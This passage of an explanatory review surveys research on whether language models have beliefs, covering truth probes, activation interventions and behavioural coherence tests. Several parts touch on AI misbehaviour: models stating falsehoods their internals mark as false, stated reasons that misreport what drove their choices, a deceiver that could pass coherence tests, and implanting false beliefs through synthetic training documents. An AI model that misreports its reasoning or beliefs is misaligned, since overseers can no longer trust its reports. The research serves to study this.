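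Marks and Tegmark also checked that the probes weren't just detecting likely text. After "The city of Paris is not in", the 70-billion-parameter model assigns "France" a higher probability than any other country, although it makes the sentence false. Truth and probability had a correlation of −0.63 across their negated statements about cities and −0.89 across those about Spanish translations. A probe that detected likely text would get most of these statements wrong.

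Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, tests another simple explanation, that probes detect only differences in wording. He trained classifiers on the letters and words of the statements, without any activations. They were right 97 to 99% of the time on number comparisons, so a probe's high accuracy within those datasets is very little evidence that it detects more than wording. But when he trained the classifiers on number comparisons and tested them on Spanish translations, they scored 49%, while the published probes scored 97%. The probes therefore achieved (0.97 − 0.49)/(1 − 0.49), or 94%, of the possible improvement over wording alone.

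The same comparison weakens the evidence from other probes. Researchers reported in 2024 that Llama 2 represents the coordinates of places around the world. Garg finds that the spelling of place names explains much of this result, but the probes still recover 63 to 77% of the possible improvement over spelling. Within New York City they do no better than spelling, so they provide no evidence of a street-level map. Probes for a user's age, gender and education also did about as well as a classifier that used only the text of the conversation.

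So there is good evidence that Llama 2 has a state that is accurate about simple facts and isn't just a record of wording or probability. But Marks and Tegmark deliberately chose uncontroversial statements. Hardly anyone believes, for example, that Chicago is in Canada, so neither their tests nor Garg's can separate truth from common belief.

### Two directions or two stages

In *Truth is Universal*, Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024) explain why probes trained without negations fail on them. They describe a statement's activation vector as approximately

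*μ* + *τt*_G + *τpt*_P,

where *μ* is the average for the subject, *τ* is 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and *p* is 1 for statements without "not" and −1 for statements with it. The direction *t*_G always points from false to true. The direction *t*_P does so only for statements without "not", and for the others it points from true to false.

Suppose, for illustration, that the part along *t*_P is twice as large as the part along *t*_G:

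| Statement | Part along *t*_G | Part along *t*_P | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| True, without "not" | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| False, without "not" | −1 | −2 | −3 |
| True, with "not" | 1 | −2 | −1 |
| False, with "not" | −1 | 2 | 1 |

A probe trained only on the top two rows could add the two parts, and would then get both bottom rows wrong. So a probe can do worse than chance on negated statements even though the model's activations distinguish all the true ones from the false ones.

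A true statement scored higher than a false one along *t*_G alone in 98% of random pairs. The direction also worked on statements in German and statements joined by "and" or "or", which weren't in its training data. Bürger and colleagues found similar pairs of directions in several models from Meta, Google and Mistral. These results are strong evidence that the models represent truth accurately, but they aren't evidence that the models use those representations, because the study left interventions for later work.

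Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, argue that the two directions reflect a computation that the model has not yet finished. In Llama 3.1 8B, a probe trained on statements about cities was nearly perfect from layer 4 onwards. But between layers 4 and 10, it ranked false negated statements above true ones in almost every comparison. At layer 7, *t*_P explained 38% of the variation related to truth and *t*_G about 10%. They were equal at layer 12, the layer that Bürger and colleagues had studied in an earlier Llama, and *t*_G dominated in the middle layers after that. So the model seems to process the facts first and negation later.

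Poulis and colleagues also found that probes trained on simple statements did badly on more complex ones. Some of their statements require counting, such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund." A probe trained on these ranked a true statement above a false one 82% of the time. A probe trained on similar statements with only two cities ranked the longer statements correctly 57% of the time, barely better than guessing. Probes trained on sums with one operation also did badly on sums with two or three. The model seems to have information about whether the longer statements are true, at least for the cities, but not in the form that the simpler probe detects.

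They didn't check whether the models could solve these problems themselves, and the models had only 2 to 9 billion parameters. If a model can't work out a three-step sum internally, it has no judgment about the answer for a probe to detect. The 2026 paper *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* reports something similar for facts. Across fourteen small models, when a model knew fewer of the facts, a single direction captured less of what a full probe could detect.

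One result from Poulis and colleagues helps address the concern that probes detect common belief rather than truth. They asked the model whether each statement was correct, and trained a probe on one-step sums such as "37 + 15 = 52". At layer 25, the probe separated true statements about cities from false ones almost perfectly, including negated ones. Many people have written down which country Paris is in, but few have ever written down a particular sum of two random numbers. An internal state that tracked only widely repeated claims would have trouble with the sums. The state the probe found might still track what a competent person would say, which differs from the truth only where competent people are wrong.

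### When the probe and the answer disagree

If a model's answers come from an internal representation of truth, the representation and the answers should usually agree. In *Cognitive Dissonance*, Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023) tested this in two older models, GPT-J and GPT2-XL, by asking each model questions directly and training a linear probe to tell right answers from wrong ones.

The probes were always at least slightly more accurate than the models' own answers. For GPT-J, they were right 71% of the time on a set of true and false claims, while the model's answers were right 50% of the time, no better than guessing. When the model confidently gives a wrong answer, a probe counts as right even if it gives the correct answer a probability of only 0.55, which doesn't show that the model knew the truth and said something else. On two of the three datasets, the probe was rarely confidently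 right when the model was confidently wrong. Most of the disagreements involved uncertainty on at least one side, and the probes' confidence matched their accuracy much better than the models' did.

The comparison also favours the probes, because they learned from many labelled examples while the models answered without any. When Liu and colleagues trained GPT2-XL on the same questions, its answers became more accurate than the probe's on two of the three datasets.

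On science exam questions, GPT-J's answers were right 84% of the time, the probe was right 89% of the time, and a weighted average of the two was right 91% of the time. Because the average beat the probe, the answers must have contained useful information that the probe missed. The accuracy of whatever this probe measures therefore doesn't explain all of GPT-J's success. Liu and colleagues suggest that the model uses several routes to an answer, and note that a linear probe may miss information stored in a more complicated form.

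Bürger and colleagues gave models a context that led them to state falsehoods, where one would expect the models' internal states and outputs to disagree. A probe trained only on simple factual statements detected these falsehoods with 94% accuracy. This suggests that the state it measures isn't just a record of what the model is about to say. But it also means that an accurate internal state doesn't guarantee a truthful answer.

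### Does the model use the mark?

*Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) gives an example of information that a model has but apparently doesn't use. The models had to predict sequences with a hidden state, like the coins of unknown bias. In OLMo-2-1B, a probe could read the best degrees of belief about the hidden state from the activations. But replacing the whole activation vector at the place examined didn't change the predictions as it should have, so they must have depended on something other than that vector.

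The evidence for truth directions is better. Marks and Tegmark report that changing activations along the truth directions they found made a model treat false statements as true and true ones as false. The directions from their simplest probe had the largest effects. This shows that the model uses these directions, but they mostly tested this by having it label statements true or false. A model could use an internal state to label sentences without using it to plan a trip.

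*When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* (2025) studies whether models retract wrong answers when given the chance. Researchers used a probe to find a state that seems to represent whether the model currently treats its answer as true, and changing this state changed how often the model retracted the answer. The state often didn't match what the model knew in other contexts, which could explain why models sometimes stand by answers they would reject if asked separately.

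The most complete test so far is *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads* by Mendozza and Søgaard (2026), which applies all four of Herrmann and Levinstein's criteria for belief. They trained linear probes on the model's main activation vectors and on individual attention heads, the separate units that carry out attention within a layer. They found the results at the heads particularly encouraging.

Researchers report that large models distinguish true from false statements well, and that pushing activations along directions found with probes reliably changes later behaviour. Probes trained on varied data yield directions that work consistently across subjects, but coherence is only moderate. They conclude that language models can have beliefs on some standard philosophical accounts, such as a minimal version of functionalism, the view that a state is a belief if it plays the right role.

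This supports the success argument, which depends most on accuracy and use. Moderate coherence matters more for the claim that a model has one settled view of the world. A model could answer most questions well with internal states that are usually accurate but sometimes represent a claim as true and a rewording of it as false. Still, to show that accuracy produces success, interventions would have to make the model worse at tasks it could do before, not just reliably change its behaviour.

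Most of these studies used open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, because outside researchers usually can't read the activations of the leading commercial ones. Larger models had more general truth directions in Marks and Tegmark's comparison, so the limits found in small models may not apply to current assistants.

### Changing what the model represents

Researchers can also change a specific piece of content in a model without changing any general marker of truth. The Anthropic researchers did this in Claude 3.5 Haiku when they replaced the model's internal representation of Texas with one of California. The model's answer changed from the right one to the wrong one they expected. This is evidence that the model had succeeded by using an accurate representation, though only for that one prompt, which the researchers chose as a success of their method.

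*Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (Steele, Wen and Han, 2026) studies prompts in which a character is mistaken. If Anna believes that a cup is blue but it is really red, capable models answer "blue" when asked what Anna thinks and "red" when asked about the cup. Steele and colleagues found that the two colours share a "slot", rather than having one kind of state for Anna's beliefs and another for reality. They also found that a separate mechanism selects the colour the question calls for.

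Researchers transferred the part of the activations that stores the colour from questions about Anna's belief to questions about reality, and vice versa. In three models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, this moved the answer 87 to 95% of the way to the transferred colour. So the stored colour doesn't seem to be marked as real or as something Anna believes.

This shows that the models use the stored colour, but that colour is accurate only about the prompt, since there is no cup. It also shows why a belief-like state may be hard to find in one place. Probing the slot would reveal "blue", but not whether the model treated "the cup is blue" as true or only as Anna's opinion. That would also require knowing how the model selects between the two.

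Another approach is to train a false belief into a model. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum et al., 2025) compared ways of implanting false facts. Stating the fact in the prompt or editing the model's parameters directly didn't implant it deeply, but further training on many artificial documents that took the fact for granted often did. The model then used the false fact in questions several steps removed from it and defended it when challenged, and probe results for it were similar to those for things the model had really learned. False facts that contradicted basic knowledge about the world were easier to dislodge, and probes could distinguish them from genuine knowledge.

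These experiments are strong evidence that the resulting states guide behaviour. They also support the success argument by showing that a model with a false belief gives wrong answers to questions that depend on it. But, like Krestnikov's experiments with consistent errors, they count against the idea that training by itself favours truth. A false claim can become as well established as a true one if enough documents assume it and it doesn't conflict too much with what else the model has learned. This suggests that much of the accuracy of models trained on ordinary text comes from the accuracy of the text.

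### Belief or acceptance?

Friedman and Duede object that probes can't distinguish belief from acceptance. They also find it odd that a model should have a second truth direction that it rarely or never uses, since we know of nothing like it in human belief. Poulis and colleagues' results largely answer this second objection, because the extra direction isn't a rival kind of belief if it is a stage in working out how "not" changes a sentence.

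The objection about acceptance is more serious, and some of the evidence strengthens it. Poulis and colleagues found that asking a model whether a statement is correct changes the truth direction. For simple statements about cities, the directions found with and without the question were almost at right angles. A model's current attitude to its own answer can also differ from what it knows in other contexts. One would expect this variation if the model accepted claims for particular purposes, but it could also mean that its beliefs are fragmented or that the probes are detecting features of the prompt.

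An experiment could separate these by varying evidence and stakes independently. A prompt could contain engineers' reports about whether a bridge can carry 20 tonnes. In some versions one engineer says it can, and in others three do. The vehicle that has to cross is either an empty remote-controlled lorry or a full school bus. Researchers would first train a probe on many other claims, using varied prompts so that mentioning children doesn't distort its output. They would then apply it to "The bridge can carry 20 tonnes".

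If the probe measures a belief, its output should rise with the number of engineers and be the same for the lorry and the bus. If it measures an acceptance, its output should be lower for the bus even when the reports are identical. If its output varies with the wording but not consistently with evidence or stakes, the probe is probably unreliable.

A steady reading wouldn't be enough, because the model might store what it believes in one place and act on an acceptance stored in another. Researchers would also have to raise or lower the state and see whether the decisions change. A belief should affect the decisions about both vehicles, but a small drop in confidence might stop only the bus. To predict where each decision should change, researchers need to know how the model weighs the possible outcomes, which they can't learn from a probe. Smolin and Wilder's comparison of many different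 outputs for the same case supplies some of the missing information about behaviour, and researchers could combine it with probes.

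## Tests of whether a model's decisions fit a belief

Researchers use probes and interventions to look for beliefs in a model's activations. On some philosophical theories, however, having a belief means answering and acting in a certain pattern, so a belief need not have its own location in the model. On those theories, researchers can look for beliefs by comparing a model's outputs with one another, without examining its activations.

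### Belief as a pattern in behaviour

A programmer once told the philosopher Daniel Dennett that a rival's chess program "thinks it should get its queen out early". The habit came from how the program's rules worked together, and no single line contained it. The description was still right, and an opponent could use it.

Dennett's view is the best-known form of interpretationism. Wilder, a computer scientist and co-author of two of the studies below, summarises it as the view that a system has beliefs if we can predict its behaviour well by treating it as at least somewhat rational and as believing what it ought to, given its information, abilities and purposes. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel holds a dispositional view that relies less on rationality. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (Freedman and Toni, 2026) describes it as the view that belief depends on how a system is consistently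 disposed to speak and act, not on how it is built. On this view, believing that Austin is the capital of Texas would largely mean having tendencies such as saying so when asked and looking for the state capitol there.

Evidence that a model relies on a collection of heuristics counts against its having beliefs only if a belief has to be an internal state. On Dennett's or Schwitzgebel's view, a model made only of narrow rules could believe that Austin is the capital of Texas, as long as the rules together produced the right pattern. But on these views Blockhead, which only retrieves stored replies, seems to have beliefs too, and many people find that hard to accept.

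Wilder points out that any behaviour can look rational if we attribute strange enough beliefs and preferences to whoever produced it, so being able to predict a model's decisions from a belief isn't enough to show that the model holds that belief. A model that books a flight to Sydney for someone visiting Australia's federal parliament may believe that parliament is in Sydney, or it may correctly believe that parliament is in Canberra and want the traveller to miss it. A useful test therefore has to fix the model's goal, or rely on conditions that hold whatever the goal is.

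### Does the stated probability cover everything the model acts on?

In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) rely on conditions of that kind. They gave models descriptions of patients and asked for the probability that the patient had a particular medical condition. In a separate conversation, they asked the same model to diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer. The four settings were structural heart disease, diabetes, fever in children and colic in crying infants, with 200 patient descriptions in each and five repetitions. The models were DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Scout, and GPT-5 with minimal and with high reasoning.

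A cautious doctor might diagnose a condition when its probability is 20%, and a bolder one only at 60%, so a single diagnosis doesn't reveal what probability the doctor believes. Yamin and colleagues therefore derived two requirements that any roughly rational agent must meet if it acts on the probability it states. These apply whatever the agent's preferences about right and wrong diagnoses, and even if its choices are somewhat random.

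One condition is sufficiency, which means that the stated probability contains all the information about whether a patient is ill that the decisions reveal. Suppose a model gives each of 100 patients a 30% chance of heart disease, and 30 of them have it. The model diagnoses heart disease in 40 of the patients, and 20 of those 40 (50%) have it, compared with 10 of the other 60 (17%). Since the stated probability was the same for everyone, the model must have based its decisions on information that it left out of that probability.

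The other condition concerns how the model's choices change as its stated probability of illness rises. Let *q*ₐ(*p*) be how often the model takes action *a* when it states a probability of *p*, and let *d*ₐ be how much more that action is worth if the patient is ill than if healthy. The sum of *q*ₐ(*p*)*d*ₐ over all actions must never fall as *p* rises. Researchers don't know the values of *d*ₐ, so they search for any set that works. If a model can only diagnose or rule out, and it diagnoses more often at 50% than at 10% or 90%, no set of values will work.

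Yamin and colleagues prove that these two conditions are all that one can test from outside without making assumptions about the model's goals. A model that meets both behaves just like some roughly rational agent that really holds the stated probabilities. A sufficiently sophisticated deceiver would also meet them, so the model could still be misreporting its probabilities.

The models' choices clearly moved in the right direction in nine of the 16 combinations of model and setting. In six others the results were compatible with this requirement, and only Llama on fever clearly violated it. But all 16 combinations failed the sufficiency test. To gauge the size of these failures, the researchers predicted each patient's true condition from the stated probability alone, then added the model's decision and measured how much the prediction error fell.

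| Setting | GPT-5, minimal reasoning | GPT-5, high reasoning | DeepSeek R1 | Llama 4 Scout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 18% | 10% | 22% | 15% |
| Infant crying | 6% | 7% | −3% | 11% |
| Fever | 0% | 2% | 2% | 5% |
| Diabetes | 0% | 1% | 0% | 30% |
| Average | 6% | 5% | 5% | 15% |

Yamin and colleagues conclude that the gaps are small for the strongest models. That is true on average, but not for heart disease, where every model's decisions contained a good deal of information that was missing from its stated probability.

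Some of this gap may be noise. When the researchers repeated a question, a model's stated probabilities typically varied by about ten percentage points. Suppose a model has a stable belief of 30% about a patient but states 20% on one occasion and 40% on another. Its decision then gives extra information about the belief, and so about the patient, even though the decision and the stated probability both come from the same belief. Yamin and colleagues showed that the gap remains after rescaling the probabilities to match the true rates of disease, but rescaling can't remove random variation.

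They also tested whether the probabilities were consistent with one another. If a patient has a 40% chance of an abnormal heart trace, and the chance of disease is 50% with an abnormal trace and 10% with a normal one, the overall chance of disease should be 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.1, or 26%. The models usually departed from this rule much more than a simple statistical predictor did, and the models whose decisions best fitted their stated probabilities did not always follow it best. A model can act fairly consistently on its stated probabilities even when those probabilities contradict one another.

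### One number behind sixteen answers

Smolin and Wilder deal with noise by treating the belief as a hidden quantity that each answer reflects imperfectly. For each case, they infer one number, *z*, between 0 and 1. In the kidney disease setting, *z* would be the model's degree of belief that the patient has the disease.

Three of the 16 outputs were reports of probability: a number, a choice among five ranges, and a choice among five phrases from "very unlikely" to "very likely". The other 13 were decisions. In one, the model decided whether to screen the patient, with no further instructions. The other 12 presented four thresholds in three ways each. For the 10% threshold, for example, the model was told in one version to screen if the probability of illness was at least 10%. In another, it decided whether to screen given that missing a case was nine times as bad as a needless test. In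 the third, it accepted or declined a bet that gained nine points if the patient was ill and lost one otherwise. Someone who cares only about the average result should make the same choice in all three.

The assumed link between belief and decision is simple. If *P* is the probability that the model says yes, then

ln(*P*/(1 − *P*)) = *α* + *β* ln(*z*/(1 − *z*)),

where the researchers estimate *α* and *β* for each kind of decision. Together these set the level of belief at which the model switches from no to yes, and *β* sets how sharply it switches. With a switching point of 10% and *β* = 4, a model would screen a patient 96% of the time when *z* is 0.2 and 5% of the time when *z* is 0.05. With *β* = 0.5, those figures would be 60% and 41%, and the belief would hardly guide the decision.

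To test this, the researchers inferred *z* for new cases from the probability reports alone and used it to predict the decisions. They then inferred *z* from the decisions and predicted the reports. Among nine models, the predictions for the most capable ones ordered the outputs correctly in 80 to 95% of comparisons and accounted for about 60 to 90% of the variation. Less capable models fitted much less well. Their decisions tended to move with *z*, but weakly and noisily, while those of the strongest models came close to switching at a fixed threshold.

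One hidden number per case seems to be enough, since predictions hardly improved when the researchers used two or allowed more flexible curves. For the best models, the answer to the one question asking for a numerical probability had over 90% of the predictive power of all the other answers combined.

This high agreement could arise without any shared belief. If a model has one rule for bets and another for probabilities, and both respond to the patient's age and blood pressure, the outputs will rise and fall together. The best evidence against this explanation comes from a harder test. The researchers fitted their equation to two of the three ways of presenting a decision, in two of the three settings, and then predicted the remaining kind of decision in the remaining setting. For the most capable models, the predictions remained very accurate. To produce this result, separate rules would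 have to agree on how strong the evidence is, not just on which patients are at higher risk. Weaker models' decisions often didn't agree in this way. Many of these models needed more confidence to accept a bet than to follow an equivalent threshold, an effect that largely disappeared in the strongest model.

The prompts also told the models to reason before answering, so a capable model could write "the risk is about 15%" and compare it with the threshold. The belief would then be partly in the text. In another experiment, Smolin and Wilder had two models write several pieces of reasoning about the same case and asked for a probability several times after each. About half of the variation in the answers for a given case came from differences between the pieces of reasoning. So the degree of belief that Smolin and Wilder infer belongs partly to a particular conversation and not only to the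 trained model. This fits Goldstein and Levinstein's suggestion that each conversation might create an agent with its own beliefs.

### Bets against the stated belief

Models did much worse in some earlier tests. In *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions In Large Language Models* (2025), Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues asked seven models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, to estimate the probability of events on the forecasting site Metaculus. They then showed the models the site's probability and asked them to bet up to $100 at matching odds. A model that estimates 30% when the site's probability is 45% should bet against the event.

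No model bet on the right side more than 79% of the time under any version of the test, and the GPT models often bet on the wrong side more than half the time. When the researchers changed the instructions about how to value money, the models' bets stayed the same in 85 to 90% of cases, so the bets followed a stable pattern, but not the one that the stated probabilities implied. Nearly all the models could choose the right side of a bet on a fair coin, which suggests that most of them understood the task.

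A model that moves its estimate from 30% towards the market's 45% should still bet against the event, only with less money, so updating on the market's probability doesn't explain bets on the wrong side. Random variation is a better explanation when the two probabilities are close, since a model whose estimate varies between 40% and 50% will sometimes bet on either side of a 45% market. But random variation should still leave a model on the right side at least half the time. Where a model did worse than that, something systematic must have pushed it the wrong way. The published sample prompt contains one worked example, a bet on "Yes", and a tendency to copy it might be part of the explanation.

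A model's bets could also contradict its stated probabilities because the probabilities it states differ from the ones it acts on. If a model states 40% but acts as though the chance were 50%, it will bet on an event when the market probability is 45%. Smolin and Wilder suggest that weaker models may have degrees of belief that guide all their answers without being "held directly in terms of probabilities". On that view, many of the bets contradict what the models stated but don't show that the models lack beliefs.

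Pal and colleagues also tested how models respond to evidence. They gave each model part of a patient's record, asked whether the patient had diabetes, then revealed the rest and asked again. They used the model's other answers to calculate what its second probability should have been under Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a probability on new evidence. The typical gap between the calculated probability and the model's actual one ranged from about 24 to 50 percentage points. For every model except GPT-4o, the second probability predicted the diagnosis less well than the first.

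But the researchers computed these probabilities from how likely the model was to output "T" or "F" as its only character, without reasoning first, which left it little room to work through a medical record. Such output probabilities are also a poor measure of belief. The models are all older than the strongest ones in Smolin and Wilder's study, so both studies could be right about the models they tested.

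### Choices that fit a pattern better than the reasons given for them

Freedman and Toni had models choose between two options, each with four features rated low, medium or high. One drug might have high efficacy and low safety, and the other medium efficacy and high safety. They estimated how heavily each model weighed each feature from its choices in 400 such problems, then used these weights to predict its choices in 100 new ones. The predictions were correct for 80.4% of the choices across four families of models and three subjects.

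They also asked the models which feature had mattered most. The answer matched the feature with the largest estimated influence in only 61.0% of cases. This figure is hard to interpret, because often only one or two features favour the chosen option, so a model could match by luck, and because naming the wrong feature was hardly a mistake when two had almost equal influence. In the quarter of cases where one feature stood out most clearly, the answers disagreed with the estimate only 11% of the time.

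A further test suggests that the estimated weights were a better guide to the models' choices than the models' own reports. In 314 cases where the two disagreed, removing the feature with the largest estimated influence from the problem changed the choice 59% of the time, while removing the feature the model had named changed it 36% of the time.

Freedman and Toni conclude that models have at most a weak, "superficial" kind of belief in these settings. "Belief" may not be the best word for what they measured. A model may weight safety heavily because it expects safer drugs to produce better results, or because it simply favours safety, and the weights don't show which. Because the problems had no single right answer, the results are evidence about whether choices follow a pattern, but not about whether any belief behind the choices is accurate.

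### Coherent and wrong

A model's decisions can fit its beliefs perfectly even when those beliefs are badly wrong. Suppose a clinic has 100 patients under 50, of whom 5 have kidney disease, and 100 patients over 70, of whom 20 have it. The clinic screens anyone whose risk is at least 10%. A model that swaps the two risks and applies this rule would screen only the younger patients. Its decisions would fit its beliefs just as well as those of a model that has the risks right and applies the same rule.

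| Model | Stated risk under 50 | Stated risk over 70 | Patients it screens | Ill patients it finds | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 5% | 20% | All those over 70 | 20 of 25 | 0.104 |
| Reversed | 20% | 5% | All those under 50 | 5 of 25 | 0.126 |

The reversed model finds a quarter as many ill patients as the accurate model does, but it always acts on its stated probabilities. It meets both of Yamin and colleagues' conditions, because its decisions add no information beyond its probabilities and it screens exactly the patients it gives the higher risk. It would also do perfectly in Smolin and Wilder's main test, which doesn't use the patients' true conditions.

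*Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) makes the same point with a forecaster who is certain that every share price will rise by exactly 150%. He is coherent because nobody can construct a Dutch book against him, a set of bets at his own odds that is sure to lose him money.

One study used Dutch books to measure how incoherent 15 models were. In one example, a model gave a probability of 0.4000 that a share's return would land in one range, 0.3833 that it would land in the neighbouring range, and 0.8167 that it would land in either one. The two separate probabilities add up to 0.7833. If each bet paid 1, someone who bought the two separate bets from the model at these prices and sold it the combined bet would gain 0.0334, whatever the share did.

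Unlike the reversed model, real models with more coherent forecasts also tended to have more accurate ones, with a correlation of 0.91 between the two rankings. Part of this correlation is arithmetic, because removing incoherence can improve accuracy without any new knowledge of the world. If a model gives both rain and no rain a probability of 0.6, its average Brier score is (0.4² + 0.6²)/2 = 0.26 whether or not it rains. Changing both probabilities to 0.5 makes them coherent and lowers the score to 0.25 in either case. Some models may also have had later share prices in their training data, which would affect their accuracy scores. The models differed much less in accuracy than in coherence. Their Brier scores all lay between 0.197 and 0.216, while the guaranteed profit per unit staked was about 100 times larger for the least coherent model than for the most coherent one.

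### Why coherence might rise with capability

In Smolin and Wilder's study, coherence rose with scores on a general index of capability. The success argument predicts this, because accurate beliefs help a model only if it acts on them. If more capable models succeed through accurate beliefs, their decisions should fit their beliefs more closely.

But better instruction-following would have much the same effect. Most of the decisions in that study came with an explicit threshold, cost or payoff, and a model that applies such rules better will look more coherent even if its risk estimates are no better than a weaker model's. More capable models are probably also better at keeping long reasoning consistent, and the prompts let them reason. Both skills help with many of the tasks in a capability index, so capability and coherence could rise together while accuracy on kidney disease stayed the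 same.

The results are still good evidence for the part of the success argument that concerns use, because something that works like a degree of belief seems to guide many different decisions in the strongest models. If such a model's decisions turn out well across varied stakes, the probabilities behind them can't be as wrong as the reversed model's.

### Do more accurate beliefs go with better decisions?

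None of these studies measured this directly, although some came close. Pal and colleagues compared seven models' accuracy on 127 forecasting questions with how closely the models' bets on other questions fitted their stated probabilities. The correlation was 0.54 or 0.64 in three versions of the test and 0.11 in the fourth. The correlations between this fit and calibration, which is how well stated probabilities match actual frequencies, ranged from −0.46 to 0.25. With only seven models, a correlation has to reach about 0.79 before chance becomes an unlikely explanation, so these figures establish very little. The researchers also didn't measure how much money the bets would have won, only whether they fitted the beliefs.

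The connection was much stronger for updating on evidence. Models that followed Bayes' theorem more closely were more accurate about diabetes, with a correlation of 0.96. For every model except GPT-4o, the probability the researchers calculated from the model's other answers predicted the diagnosis better than the probability the model stated. This is good evidence that coherence helped accuracy in that task. But the test compared a model's probabilities with each other, and no decision depended on them.

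Smolin and Wilder did use true outcomes in one check. They found that a capable model's decisions contained little information about who was ill, who was the werewolf or how an experiment had turned out beyond what its inferred belief already contained. The reversed model would pass this check too. Yamin and colleagues also had each patient's true condition, but treated accuracy as a separate question. Their heart disease results suggest that the accuracy of a model's stated probabilities can't explain all of its success, since its decisions used information that those probabilities lacked.

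Researchers could make the missing comparison with the kind of data these studies already collected. They would score each model's stated probabilities against the true outcomes, add up the penalties for its wrong decisions at several thresholds, and check whether models with more accurate probabilities had lower totals. Changing the accuracy of one model's beliefs would be more informative. For instance, researchers could give the model a misleading laboratory result for some patients and a correct one for others. This would be the behavioural counterpart of changing a belief inside the model if, after the misleading results, its stated probabilities became less accurate and its decisions became worse by the amount those probabilities implied.

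Interpretationists face the worry about circularity here too, because "its beliefs are accurate" and "its decisions suit the facts" come close to describing the same pattern. As with internal states, the remedy is to infer the belief from some outputs and test it on others. If a model's probability reports show that it has the risks for older and younger patients the wrong way round, we can predict, before it makes any decisions, that it will screen the wrong patients.
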